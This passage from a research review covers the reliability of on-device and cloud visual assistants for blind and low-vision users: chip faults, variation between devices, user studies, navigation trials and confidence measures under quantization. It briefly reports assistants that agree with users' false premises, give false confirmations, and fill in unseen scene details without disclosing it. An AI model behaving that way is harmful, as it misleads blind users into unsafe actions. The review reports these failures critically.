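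Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, flipped many bits in each run. Accuracy fell as the number of flips rose, until the networks did no better than chance, and the 32-bit values were again the most sensitive. The team then simulated faults during training to make the networks more tolerant of them. After this training, MobileNetV2, a small image network designed for phones, withstood three times as many flips within a 1% loss of accuracy, and a simpler network withstood over 50% more. Accuracy without faults stayed the same. These gains assume hardware that protects the 32-bit values, because the team left those values out of the training experiment.

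All of these chip experiments start with a fault that has already happened, so they do not measure how often faults occur in phones. They were also designed for satellites and particle physics, where radiation is far stronger than in a pocket. Suppose a fault changes the answer 30% of the time and affects one picture in a billion, a rate invented for illustration. Chip faults would then cause about three wrong answers in ten billion pictures, far fewer than blur causes. Ranking chip faults against ordinary mistakes would require a measured fault rate for consumer phones.

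### The same model on different phones

Results can also differ between phones when nothing is broken. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, mounted five phones in front of a screen in a darkened room and photographed the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks. The same version of MobileNetV2 classified all the photographs. Its accuracy was between 59% and 64% for every phone, but it often classified different pictures correctly depending on the phone. The team counted the pictures that produced at least one right and one wrong answer, then repeated the count while varying one stage of the process at a time.

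| What varied | Pictures with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Five phones, from camera to answer | 14–17% |
| Two image-processing programs | 14.1% |
| Four file formats | 9.7% |
| Three levels of JPEG compression | 7.6% |
| Five phones given identical picture files | 0.64% |

The 14.1% comes from two desktop programs, ImageMagick and Photoshop, which the researchers used as substitutes for phones' own image processors because they could not control those directly. The programs alone produced almost as much disagreement as the five phones did, so they may differ from each other more than phone processors do. The 0.64% arose because some phones decoded JPEG files differently, and it disappeared when the team used another format.

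The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since phone cameras and the models behind visual assistants have changed a great deal. It still shows why a maker should test on many devices before release, because average accuracy was similar across phones but results differed on about one picture in seven. Results also varied on a single phone, where the model labelled two photographs of a water bottle, taken about a second apart with the phone untouched, as "bubble" and "water bottle". The model's confidence was low for most of the disputed pictures, which a confidence threshold could catch, but for a noticeable minority it was very high on one phone and low on another.

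Training can reduce the disagreement between phones. After ordinary training on Samsung photographs, the model's results differed between a Samsung phone and an iPhone for 7.2% of pictures. Adding the matching iPhone photographs and rewarding the model for treating each pair alike cut this to 3.9%. With ten iPhone photographs of each type of object, the figure was 4.2%.

### Reports of wrong values and faulty updates

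In 2020, the choice of processor made almost no difference. Newer models depend more on routines written for particular chips, and developers have reported several cases where these routines apparently failed.

In January 2026 a developer found that language models produced gibberish on his iPhone 16 Pro Max but worked on an iPhone 15 Pro and a Mac. He asked the same model "What is 2+2?" on each device and printed the intermediate values. The inputs matched on both phones, but later in the calculation one value was 42.625 on the iPhone 15 Pro and 1,298 on the iPhone 16 Pro Max. The Mac's value matched the older phone's. He concluded that his phone was defective. On February 1 he added that the same software worked on a new iPhone 17 Pro Max, which he took as confirmation.

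That test cannot show whether the chip was broken, because the new phone was a different model. Other programmers pointed to a fix, published the day after his article, for a bug in MLX, the software library he had used. They said the library wrongly treated the iPhone 16 Pro as having a newer kind of accelerator, and so calculated wrong values without reporting an error. At least one programmer doubted that the fix affected this phone. A software fault is at least as likely as a broken chip. A second iPhone 16 Pro Max running the same version of the library would have been a much better test.

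A broken chip affects one person, while a faulty routine can affect everyone with the same model of phone. The symptom here was obvious, but a smaller numerical error in a scene-description model might produce a fluent sentence about the wrong object.

A system update can cause faults in an app that its maker has not changed. *MPS SDPA Attention Kernel Regression on A14-class (M1) in macOS 26.3.1*, a post on Apple's developer forum by the makers of an audio app, reports that their model began to crash or produce garbage on M1 Macs after the update to macOS 26. The app still worked on newer Macs. It also worked on the M1 when restricted to the CPU, but too slowly to be practical. The makers first learned of the problem from a customer. A later reply says that version 26.4 fixed it. Other developers reported that some models hung after the update to 26.4 in a way that bypassed the app's normal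 error handling, so the app could not easily tell the user about the failure.

New hardware can also expose a weakness. *MPS bf16 softmax produces NaN on M5 Max (regression from M4)* describes invalid values on a Mac with an M5 Max chip that the M4 did not produce. The fault occurred in softmax, a formula that turns scores into shares that add up to 1. Programmers often make a model ignore an item by giving it a huge negative score, such as −1,000,000,000. An Apple engineer replied that one 16-bit format cannot store numbers beyond ±65,504, and that this score became minus infinity on his machine. If every score in a row is minus infinity, softmax has no valid result.

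These are case reports, mostly from Macs, and none concerns a visual assistant. They show that such faults happen but not how often, because people whose devices work normally have no reason to post about it.

### How a device can check itself

Frame timestamps are the simplest defense against a frozen camera. The app compares the time of capture with the current time and rejects any frame that is too old. An obstacle detector might set the limit at 0.2 seconds, the time a walker takes to cover 28 centimeters. This check fails if faulty software puts a new timestamp on an old picture, so the app can also compare the pixels of successive frames. A working sensor always adds a little random noise, so two identical frames suggest a freeze. A picture that stays still while the phone's motion sensor detects a turn also suggests one.

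A darkness test, which measures average brightness, detects a dead camera or a fully covered lens. It also flags an unlit room, and a blind user may not know that the lights are off. Turning on the flash can help separate these cases, because it brightens the image of a dark room but not the image from a dead camera. A partly blocked lens is harder to detect. Dirt on the lens stays in the same part of the picture while the scene behind it moves, so an app can look for a patch that never changes across many frames. This works for video but not for a single photograph.

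Checksums detect altered weights. In the simplest version, the app stores the sum of the weights and recalculates it later. Weights of 3, 10 and −4 add up to 9, but if a bit flip turns the 3 into −125, the sum becomes −119. Two errors can cancel out in a plain sum, so engineers use more elaborate formulas that make this very unlikely. If the check fails, the app can reload the model from storage. Running the check for every picture would waste time and power because the app would have to read hundreds of megabytes each time, but checking only at startup would miss any later flips.

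A related method checks the arithmetic. Jonckers and colleagues suggest a version that takes little extra work and repeats any faulty calculation. Suppose a layer has inputs 5 and 6, and calculates two outputs using the weights (1, 2) and (3, 4). The outputs are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. The chip can also get this total by adding the weights for each input, which gives 4 and 6, and then calculating 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56. If a fault turns the 39 into 167, the totals no longer match. The extra work is small in a large layer because one additional sum covers all the outputs.

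These checks may miss a routine that is wrong for a particular chip, since the weights may be intact and the picture fresh. A stored test picture is better suited to finding this fault. The maker runs the picture on a device known to work and saves the result, and the app repeats the test at startup and after every system update. The app should compare some intermediate values as well as the answer, because a fault can distort the scores without changing the answer on an easy picture. It should also allow small differences, since chips round numbers slightly differently. The discrepancy on the iPhone 16 Pro Max was far too large to be explained by rounding.

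On a slow phone, where one description takes 27 seconds, the app could run this test while the phone is charging. The test can miss faults, because a single picture uses only part of what a model has learned and an intermittent fault may not occur during the test. It also doesn't check the lens or sensor, because it uses a stored picture. To test those, the app could ask the user to photograph a known object, such as a printed card supplied with the device, but a poor result might only mean that the card was out of frame.

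## Surveys, diaries and trials with blind participants

A device can check its own camera, memory and arithmetic, but a model that works as its makers intended can still identify a can of pears as peaches, and then only the user can notice the error. Researchers have studied whether BLV users notice such errors and whether the tools help them move and act safely. Participants in most of these studies used models that ran on servers. None of the studies compared a compressed model with its original, and rare inputs come up mainly in participants' anecdotes.

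### Wrong labels that users accept

Hong and Kacorri (2024) ran the most direct test of whether users notice errors in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*. They delivered an iPhone and 15 grocery products to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people, three of them totally blind, and observed them by video. Participants picked up a product at random, photographed it and listened to the app's label. They then said whether the label was right and how sure they were. Each person went through the 15 products twice. The app sent every picture to a server, where an image classifier chose the label. If the classifier's confidence was too low, the app said "Don't know" and the participant took another photograph.

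The labels were right 76% of the time. The averages below are for the 30 trials that each person completed.

| Outcome | Trials per participant | Participant was certain or very certain |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, accepted | 21.8 | 90% |
| Wrong label, accepted | 3.7 | 84% |
| Wrong label, rejected | 3.2 | 76% |
| Right label, rejected | 0.8 | 40% |

On average, participants caught 49% of the wrong labels, though individuals varied widely. About one in seven of the labels they accepted was wrong. Their certainty was a poor guide to accuracy, since about 14% of the labels they accepted with certainty were wrong, compared with about 21% of those they accepted with some doubt. A user who rechecked only the labels they doubted would have missed 84% of the wrong labels they had accepted.

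Participants did not get better at catching errors with practice. They caught 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant, and they decided faster the second time. Eight of the 12 still said afterwards that errors were not hard to identify.

The test was easier than daily life because participants knew which 15 products were possible and had been asked to look for mistakes, but harder because the set included products that feel the same, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke. The classifier was also an old design, so its error rate is weak evidence of how often current assistants fail. But most of the mistakes a better model still makes may be between near-identical products, and those are the hardest for a blind person to catch.

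### Two weeks of everyday questions

In daily life, nobody tells users to expect errors. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 experienced blind and low-vision users the VisionPal app for two weeks in late 2024. The app used GPT-4o, a cloud model, to describe each photograph in one sentence and then answer questions about it. The researchers compared the output with the photographs from 551 uses.

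The opening descriptions were good, and 92% of them contained nothing false. The answers to follow-up questions were much less reliable.

| Outcome | All answerable questions | Questions about text and graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or partly correct, nothing false | 346 | 64 |
| Partly or wholly false | 122 | 54 |
| Declined | 59 | 28 |
| Ignored the question or failed to respond | 22 | 10 |
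| Total | 549 | 156 |

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues report a false-answer rate of 22%, but the denominator includes questions the app declined or failed to answer. Among the answers it gave, 26% contained something false, and for text and graphics the share was 46%. Many of these errors were small and plausible, such as a wrong cooking time or a dose of 200 milligrams instead of 100. The figures also leave out 77 questions that could not be answered from the photographs, which are often cases where an assistant should decline.

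When VisionPal did decline to read something, it was usually because the content seemed sensitive. It read out one participant's letter about his salary but refused to read another's mail. When text was illegible, it tended to guess in a confident tone, so users could not take an answer as a sign that the photograph was legible.

Participants rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.8 out of 5 on average, and gave one of the two lowest ratings in only 26 of the 446 completed diary entries. They typically gave low ratings when they discovered a mistake right away, by acting on the answer or asking someone. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mold, was told that none was visible, and then heard from a friend that there was some. The participant might have rated the same answer highly if the friend had not pointed out the mold.

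The same team's earlier diary study used an older captioning model, and both the accuracy of the descriptions and users' trust were much lower. Trust seems to have risen with the quality of the descriptions, and users may extend it to follow-up answers that are less reliable. One participant gradually stopped cross-checking as accurate answers accumulated.

The researchers asked participants not to make critical decisions based only on the app, so the diaries may understate how much people use such tools when more is at stake. Newer models probably read text better than this version of GPT-4o. The study did not test a model small enough to run on a phone.

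### What users rely on and which mistakes they remember

Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States in March 2025. All of them used screen readers and regularly had AI describe images, and more than 80% had a university degree, so they are probably more practiced with these tools than most blind and low-vision people.

Despite makers' warnings, about two-thirds of participants relied mostly or entirely on AI to read food labels, and 45% did so for medication labels. For allergen information, 37% did. Yet more than half preferred human help when safety mattered most. Privacy may explain part of the contradiction, since medicine labels raise concerns about both privacy and safety. When privacy was the main concern, 56% preferred AI, and some were embarrassed to discuss personal matters with a stranger.

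More than half of the respondents said they rarely, very rarely or never checked product captions with a sighted person. One likely reason is the added time and effort. Nearly half already needed two to four minutes to get the information they wanted, and most took two or three photographs.

Respondents also rated how often they met each kind of error, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Missing information was the most frequent, at 3.8. One person learned that a can contained beans but not which kind, and another got every detail of a lipstick except its color. Partly correct captions followed at 3.3, then inaccurate ones at 3.2, and completely invented ones came last at 2.7.

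This ranking partly reflects how easy the errors are to notice. Someone who asks for a lipstick's color knows when the answer leaves it out but may never find out if the color is wrong. Invented details could therefore be more common than the survey suggests. Hong and Kacorri's interviews also suggest that users miss errors. Participants described their experience with 20 app installations. For six of these, they said they never encountered a recognition error, and for nine, they never verified the output. One man knew that his app sometimes named the wrong canned soup, but said, "I don't consider it wrong enough to call it wrong."

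The most serious mistakes in the survey were often near-misses. One respondent's assistant identified canned pears as canned peaches, and her husband is very allergic to peaches. This mistake would only have kept him from eating safe fruit, but a model that confuses the two may well also identify peaches as pears, which would put him in danger. Other respondents had heard the wrong names for medicines. One called the pharmacy because a course of tablets was taking too long to finish, and by then had presumably been taking the wrong tablets, or the wrong number of them, for some time.

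### Guidance for taking a better photograph

Two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photograph was the hardest part of getting a caption. Seeing AI uses beeps to guide users to a barcode, a process one respondent called "a game of hot and cold." Fourteen respondents praised the beeps, while 27 had mixed or negative experiences, including misleading signals and trouble finding the barcode at all.

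Be My AI comments on a photograph after the user has taken it. Of the 47 people who discussed this feedback, 26 were positive. The others often said that it reported a problem without explaining how to fix it. For example, a message that the lighting is poor is not much use to someone who cannot tell where the light is coming from. One participant wrote, "Many of us have been blind since birth ..."

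Respondents scored the tools between 2.1 and 2.8 out of 4 for helping them assess faults in their photographs. The lowest scores were for a badly placed hand and for distance from the object. Even when a tool rejected a photograph, only six people felt very or extremely confident that they knew why.

Hong and Kacorri observed what participants did when an app answered "Don't know" without explaining why. After 119 of the 216 "Don't know" responses, participants rotated the product to show another side. They moved the camera around it 29 times and put the product somewhere else 23 times. These were sensible guesses, but participants got an average of two "Don't know" responses before the app returned a label. An app that told the user the left side of the label was out of frame would remove some of the guesswork.

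### Assistants that watch live video

An assistant that receives live video can give advice while the user is still aiming the camera. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025), eight blind and low-vision people tried ChatGPT's video mode indoors and outdoors, in sessions of about two hours. ChatGPT asked one participant to tilt a package away from the light, confirmed that the glare had gone and then read the label. It also correctly identified which of three chocolate bars had the most cocoa.

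It did much worse when the user was moving. It did not keep describing a changing scene, so participants had to repeat the same question, and its distances and directions were sometimes wrong. Its answers were also too agreeable, which led to false confirmations and potentially harmful guidance. Some replies included requests to check something by sight, and it never fully adapted after users explained that they were blind. Two researchers accompanied each participant and stepped in when necessary, so the study could identify dangerous advice but could not measure how often it would have led to injury.

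An assistant's tendency to agree with users is a particular concern with small models. The one in Erol's experiment accepted almost every false premise. Users can reduce the risk by asking "What does the sign say?" instead of "Is this the exit?", because the first question does not suggest an answer.

*Sighted by Default* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 BLV people, seven of whom had used AI assistants and were all frustrated by unreliable output. One said the AI filled in parts of the scene it could not see clearly and did not disclose this. Ten of the 15 stressed that delay was dangerous in changing surroundings, and one wanted obstacle warnings precise "to half a second." On-device models could help by removing the network delay, but Smol-VL-BLV takes 27 seconds per picture, which would be far too slow.

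Participants also wanted assistants to indicate when an answer was uncertain. A participant in the diary study asked for this too, suggesting wording such as "I can't be too sure." Smol-VL-BLV's training, however, penalized such hedges.

Zhao and colleagues then built VIA-Agent, an assistant instructed to express doubt about uncertain details and leave out the least certain ones. Nine BLV people used it to find their way and fetch objects. They took 92 seconds on average, compared with 117 seconds with Doubao, a commercial assistant, and succeeded about as often. These figures do not measure whether users caught more false statements. Leaving out uncertain details could also endanger users if one of those details is a possible step down.

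### How users check an answer and what gets past them

For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people, all but one totally blind, and found four main ways they test an assistant. They try an app on familiar things where mistakes are harmless, use their other senses, ask sighted people, and compare apps or devices. Participants in Hong and Kacorri's study also used context and repeated photographs.

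The table combines cases from these studies with some likely limits of each check.

| Check | A mistake it can catch | A mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Touch, weight and sound | Chicken broth labeled as diced tomatoes | Diet Coke labeled as Coca-Cola |
| Smell | Garlic powder labeled as turmeric | The same mistake with a sealed jar |
| Context and memory | A medicine the user has never taken | 200 milligrams read as 100 |
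| Another photograph | A misreading caused by blur | A product the model never learned |
| A second app | An error peculiar to the first app | An error that both apps share |
| A sighted person | Mold on cheese | A detail the user does not think to ask about |

These checks work best when the wrong answer is far from the truth. One survey respondent, whose app described boots as food, spotted the mistake without help. The dangerous errors get the category, shape and weight right and only one detail wrong, often the one the user wanted. One of Alharbi's participants had a work document with a deadline written as "10/01", meaning January 10. Seeing AI announced that the paperwork was due on October 1. The sentence was fluent and the date was possible, so nothing in it suggested an error.

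A second app is a good check only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two apps each mislabel one photograph in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only one photograph in 25, and they will seldom name the same wrong product. If both apps use the same model, almost all their mistakes may be the same. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues note that Seeing AI and Be My AI have both used models of the GPT-4 type, so agreement between these two may be weaker confirmation than it seems. Phone apps that share the operating system's built-in model would pose the same problem.

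The interviews also contain some of the few user reports about rare content. One man shops at a small store that sells imported Mexican food. He spent about six minutes finding the barcode on one product, only for Seeing AI to say that it could not recognize it. The failure wasted his time but did not mislead him. Another participant owned a shirt with a picture of an Apsara, a figure from Cambodian dance, and Seeing AI described her as an animal. The participant caught the mistake because none of their shirts had an animal on it, but the same description of a shirt in a shop would have been much harder to question.

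### Mobilio and other trials of finding the way

Mobilio is the clearest recent example of an on-device system that BLV people have tested while walking. The app runs entirely on the phone, according to Harvard SEAS's *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision* (August 2026). Its vision model labels sidewalks, crosswalks and roads in the camera image. Raymond Liu, who developed the app with Patrick Slade, trained the model on images taken from a pedestrian's viewpoint because most public street images come from cars, and models trained on those often misclassify the surfaces that matter to walkers. The app combines the model's output with GPS, motion sensors and, where available, LiDAR, then plays beeps from the direction the user should turn. It measures how closely each user follows the beeps and adjusts them accordingly.

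The study had fourteen participants, nine blind and five with a visual impairment, according to Nature Asia's press release *Engineering* (2026). They wore the phone on their chests and carried a white cane. Each person walked a planned outdoor route and an indoor obstacle course, once with Mobilio and once with Google Maps.

| Course | Result with Mobilio and a cane, compared with Google Maps and a cane |
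|---|---|
| Outdoor route | 13% less time, 72% fewer verbal corrections |
| Indoor obstacle course | 41% fewer contacts with obstacles, 17% more time |

Harvard's account mentions the faster outdoor walk and the fewer indoor contacts but not the extra time indoors. The extra time matters because people who walk more slowly may bump into fewer things even without an app. Pittet's trial of the NOA vest had the same pattern. Google Maps doesn't detect obstacles, so the indoor comparison was in effect between the cane alone and the cane with Mobilio. A fairer test would also have participants walk the course at the slower pace with only a cane.

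Participants received verbal corrections, so someone was close enough to help when they went wrong. Needing 72% fewer corrections is a real improvement, but a person walking alone would have had nobody to give them. Neither account gives the number of contacts or corrections, so readers cannot tell whether a typical person went from ten contacts to six or from two to about one.

*NaviNote* (Chen, Aleotti and colleagues, 2026) tested a phone system that locates the user to within a meter by matching the camera's view to a stored scan of the area. In a public square, 14 of 16 blind and low-vision participants reached their destination with it, compared with six using a baseline system. The researchers had scanned the square beforehand, and market stalls or scaffolding put up after the scan could make matching harder. Most of the team worked for Niantic Spatial, which develops this kind of positioning.

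NYU Langone Health reports that 20 blind and low-vision people took less time, made fewer wrong turns and had fewer cane contacts when they used its app UNav than when they followed directions given in person. This is a more demanding comparison than one with GPS, because a person can adapt directions to the traveler.

Some studies with BLV participants do not measure safety. In *AIDEN*, Marquez-Carpintero, Gomez-Donoso and colleagues (2025) had 28 visually impaired people try an assistant that uses vibration to guide them to objects. The participants found it easy to use and satisfying. But a questionnaire about acceptance cannot reveal errors that users failed to notice, and the researchers say the sample is too small for broad conclusions.

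### How often blind people take part

Researchers publish many systems without testing them with the people they are meant for. Zandi and colleagues compared 22 representative navigation systems and found that only five had been tested with people confirmed to be blind or to have low vision. Those five studies had a median of 12 participants, and 21 of the 82 participants in total were sighted people wearing blindfolds.

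The 22 systems are not a random sample, and the survey team's keyword search could have missed some user studies. But Alharbi and colleagues cite a separate review, by Gamage and colleagues, in which 82% of studies of smart visual aids did not involve blind people. The two figures are similar, so testing without blind participants appears to be normal in this field.

Blindfolded volunteers are a poor substitute for blind participants, because trials with them can overstate or understate how much a device helps blind users. The volunteers lack a blind traveler's practice, so they may depend more on the device and benefit more from it, but they may also miss errors that a blind person would catch from an echo or a change in the ground.

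Two of the five studies come closer to ordinary use. Bai and colleagues tested smart glasses with 20 visually impaired people rather than blindfolded sighted people. Gao and colleagues followed 12 blind and low-vision volunteers for seven months, the longest period of the five. A longer study gives users more time to encounter bad weather, unfamiliar places and worn equipment.

### Rare hazards, bad weather and faults

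A short trial will probably miss dangerous failures that are uncommon. If a failure occurs on a fraction p of walks, the chance that n independent walks include none is:

P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an app fails dangerously on one walk in 500. If 14 participants each took one walk, there would be a 97% chance that none of them had such a failure. Researchers would need about 1,500 walks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A person who goes out twice a day would experience one about every eight months. According to Harvard's account, Mobilio is about as consistent as a human guide at getting users to their destination without major errors, but a trial of 14 people is too small to show whether that holds for rare errors.

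Liu and Slade acknowledge that Mobilio needs testing in more places, in different weather and over longer periods. Rain can put drops on the lens and reflections on the pavement, and darkness hides detail that the vision model needs. LiDAR supplies its own light, so a phone that has it could keep detecting obstacles at night even if the vision model failed to detect the edge of the sidewalk. A user who heard the usual obstacle warnings might assume that the path guidance was equally reliable.

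Testing specific hazards is more efficient than waiting for users to encounter them. In a field trial that Zandi and colleagues cite, Silva and Wimalaratne tested a sensor belt with five BLV and five blindfolded people. The belt detected 98% of obstacles straight ahead but only 67% of drop-offs, because its ultrasonic beam was poorly suited to sensing them. An average over all hazards could have hidden this gap if most of the obstacles had been boxes and walls.

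Researchers could test faults in the same way. On a course with foam obstacles, they could freeze the camera picture for two seconds or replace a correct label with a similar wrong one, then record how many participants noticed, how long they took and what they did next. Participants would have to agree in advance to some false guidance, without knowing when. Walks without faults would show whether participants had also begun to distrust correct guidance.

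## Experiments on detecting failures and falling back

In Hong and Kacorri's test, blind users accepted slightly more than half of the wrong labels they heard. A device could prevent some of these mistakes if it recognized doubtful answers and then, for example, asked for another picture or contacted a cloud model. Researchers have tested ways to detect doubtful answers and ways to respond to them, but seldom both together. The main experiment on detection covered compression and damaged pictures, but did not include rare objects or blind participants. Most tests of responses had BLV participants, but none compared a compressed model with its original.

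### Signals of doubt

The signals that require the least computation come from the picture. Besides testing for darkness, an app can look for a large share of pure white pixels, which indicates overexposure, and for weak contrast between neighboring pixels, which suggests blur. A phone can calculate all of these while the user is still aiming the camera. But a sharp, well-lit photo of a product the model wasn't trained to recognize will pass all of these checks.

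An out-of-distribution score estimates how unlike the training data an input is, usually from the scores that the model gives each possible class. Maximum softmax probability converts these scores into probabilities and takes the largest. Energy combines the scores without turning them into shares, so their overall size still counts:

maximum softmax probability = max exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j))

energy = −log Σ exp(s(j))

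Here s(i) is the score for class i, and the sums run over all classes. A low probability or a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. The scores below are invented to show the difference.

| Object in the picture | Score for "soup" | Score for "paint" | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar soup tin | 9.1 | 3.0 | 0.998 | −9.1 |
| A tin that resembles both | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.52 | −4.8 |
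| An object that resembles neither | 4.2 | −1.9 | 0.998 | −4.2 |

"Soup" scores 6.1 higher than "paint" in both the first and third rows, so its probability is equally high in both. Only the energy shows that both scores in the third row are weak. Bouguerra and colleagues tested probability and energy on CLIP-type models, along with methods that make more use of the model's text encoder. The text-based methods consistently did better, but only slightly better than energy on standard tests.

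A generative model produces a probability for each token it writes, and an app can average these over the answer. If "tomato soup" takes two tokens with probabilities of 0.96 and 0.58, the average is 0.77. In a longer answer, the average can stay high even when an important word is uncertain. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the token for a dose has 0.30, the average is still 0.96. An app could check numbers and product names separately, but only if it can get the probabilities from the model's software, and many commercial cloud models do not provide them.

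An app can also ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number. This works with any generative model, but the stated confidence is also generated text and may have little to do with the probabilities the model assigned to its answer.

### Calibration error and AUROC

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, with larger groups given more weight:

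calibration error = Σ (n(b)/N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model states 90% confidence for each of 100 answers and gets 90 of them right. All the answers fall into one group, so the gap is zero and the model is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is useless for catching mistakes, because it is the same for the 10 wrong answers as for the 90 right ones. Any threshold would either accept all 100 answers (at 85%, for example) or reject them all (at 95%).

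Error-detection AUROC measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. If three right answers have confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two wrong ones have 0.70 and 0.50, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A model that always states 90% confidence ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as assigning confidence at random.

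A risk-coverage curve shows how abstaining changes an app's error rate. In the same example, an app that gave only its two most confident answers would have 40% coverage and no errors. Giving three answers would raise the error rate to 33%, and giving all five would raise it to 40%. The area under the curve is the average error rate across all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Here it is about 0.20.

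### Three versions of one model on damaged photographs

Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, used these measures to compare three versions of Qwen2-VL: the model with 2 billion weights (2B) at 16 bits and at 4 bits, and the model with 7 billion weights (7B) at 4 bits. Each version identified the dishes in the same 100 food photographs by choosing from four names. Software damaged the photographs in six ways (heavy JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and reduced resolution), each at three strengths. With the undamaged photographs, this gave 1,900 answers per version. The models also had to output a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the software separately recorded the token probabilities of the answer.

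| Measure | 2B, 16-bit | 2B, 4-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all conditions | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Accuracy, strongest low light | 60% | 59% | 80% |
| AUROC of token probabilities | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Replies that included a confidence number | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve, token probabilities | 0.017 | 0.048 | 0.008 |

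Storing the 2B model in 4 bits lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points, but the AUROC of its token probabilities fell from 0.95 to 0.80. A wrong answer now had higher confidence than a right one in about one pair in five, up from one in twenty. An app would therefore lose much of its ability to tell which answers to withhold, and a maker who compared only accuracy would miss this. The 4-bit 7B model had higher accuracy and a higher AUROC than even the 16-bit 2B model.

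Stated confidence was a poor signal in every version. For the 16-bit 2B model, its calibration error was 0.011, compared with 0.053 for token probabilities, but its AUROC was only 0.56, close to the example of a constant 90%. Even in the 7B model, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.60 or less in eight of the 19 conditions, including all three levels of low light. The prompt contained a sample reply with a confidence of 85, which may have led the models to give similar numbers, so another prompt might do somewhat better.

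Low light and glare reduced accuracy the most, while blur, rotation and reduced resolution hardly affected it. In the strongest glare, the 7B model was 13 points more accurate than the 4-bit 2B model. In the dimmest light, the gap was 21 points, but the 7B model still got one in five photographs wrong.

### One threshold in good and bad light

An app normally uses one confidence threshold for all conditions. Ferdous set each model's threshold so that the model gave an answer for 90% of the undamaged photographs, then applied the same threshold to the damaged ones.

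| Model and photographs | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, 4-bit: undamaged | 90% | 98% |
| 2B, 4-bit: strongest low light | 48% | 88% |
| 2B, 4-bit: strongest glare | 65% | 82% |
| 7B, 4-bit: undamaged | 90% | 100% |
| 7B, 4-bit: strongest low light | 39% | 100% |
| 7B, 4-bit: strongest glare | 44% | 100% |

At these rates, if a user takes 1,000 photographs in strong glare, the 4-bit 2B model answers 650 and gets about 117 wrong, all of which passed the confidence check. The 4-bit 7B model answers 440 with no observed error. The smaller model still gives more right answers, about 533 compared with 440, so someone sorting familiar tins might prefer it, though someone checking a package for nuts should not.

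"No observed error" is based on only about 44 answers. Even if the true error rate were 6.6%, 44 answers would contain no errors one time in twenty, and about 29 of the 440 answers would be wrong. In the strongest low light, the 7B model identified 80 of the 100 photographs correctly but answered only 39, so it withheld 41 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones. Ferdous recommends that apps that may encounter severe low light check picture quality before running the model. The app could also use that check to prompt the user to turn on a lamp, which might let the model give many of the answers it would otherwise withhold.

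The experiment used only one model family and 100 photographs. The 7B model averaged only six or seven errors per condition, so some AUROC figures depend on very few errors. Ferdous did not test the 7B model at 16 bits, so it is unclear whether compression weakened its confidence signal too. The multiple-choice questions always listed the correct name, whereas an assistant has to find it among thousands. The simulated glare brightened the whole picture, but a reflection on a shiny packet may hide only the product name.

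All three versions ran on a server graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. The 4-bit 7B model's weights take up about 3.5 gigabytes and the 16-bit 2B model's about 4, so the larger model would be no harder to fit on a phone. But it would be much slower, because it does more than three times as much calculation for each token.

### Why CLIP-type models gave a different result

Bouguerra and colleagues tested whether confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and found that quantization sometimes improved this separation in CLIP-type models. This does not contradict Ferdous, who tested whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because a model can name an unfamiliar object correctly or misread a familiar one. The gains in CLIP-type models also came at 8 bits, in versions that had kept nearly all their accuracy, and often after quantization-aware training,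 whereas Ferdous converted a finished model to 4 bits without such training.

Across about 466,000 runs, Bouguerra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between a CLIP-type model's accuracy and its ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. But in Ferdous's 2B model, accuracy stayed stable while error detection fell sharply. Makers of generative assistants therefore should not assume that stable accuracy means a stable confidence signal, and they need to measure that signal's AUROC on the compressed version they intend to release.

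### Asking for another picture

Taking a new photograph requires no network connection and shares no data with anyone else. It can also help a great deal, as the second photograph of the Mucinex box did in the test by Garg and colleagues.

Guidance is most useful before the user takes the picture. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (2026) describes a 2025 test of an app that helps blind sellers photograph their products. The app looks for the product ten times a second and announces its position on a three-by-three grid. Using the app, four blind and low-vision participants placed the product an average of 46 pixels from the center, compared with 123 pixels with Seeing AI and 127 with the iPad's own camera. The app clearly improved centering with almost no delay, but a centered product can still have its label facing away from the camera. The app's detector, COCO-SSD, also recognizes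 only a fixed set of everyday objects, so it may give no help with an unfamiliar one.

Advice given after the user takes a picture has been less helpful. *Say It My Way* (2026) studied blind users' conversations with a visual assistant. Most people who struggled to take a usable picture had the object out of focus or partly cropped, but the assistant gave general tips, such as making sure the room was well lit. Participants in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues wanted more specific instructions. One suggestion was for the assistant to say that a receipt is upside down and tell the user to turn it while keeping the phone in place. Another was for it to ask what the user wants to focus on, then guide the camera until that is centered.

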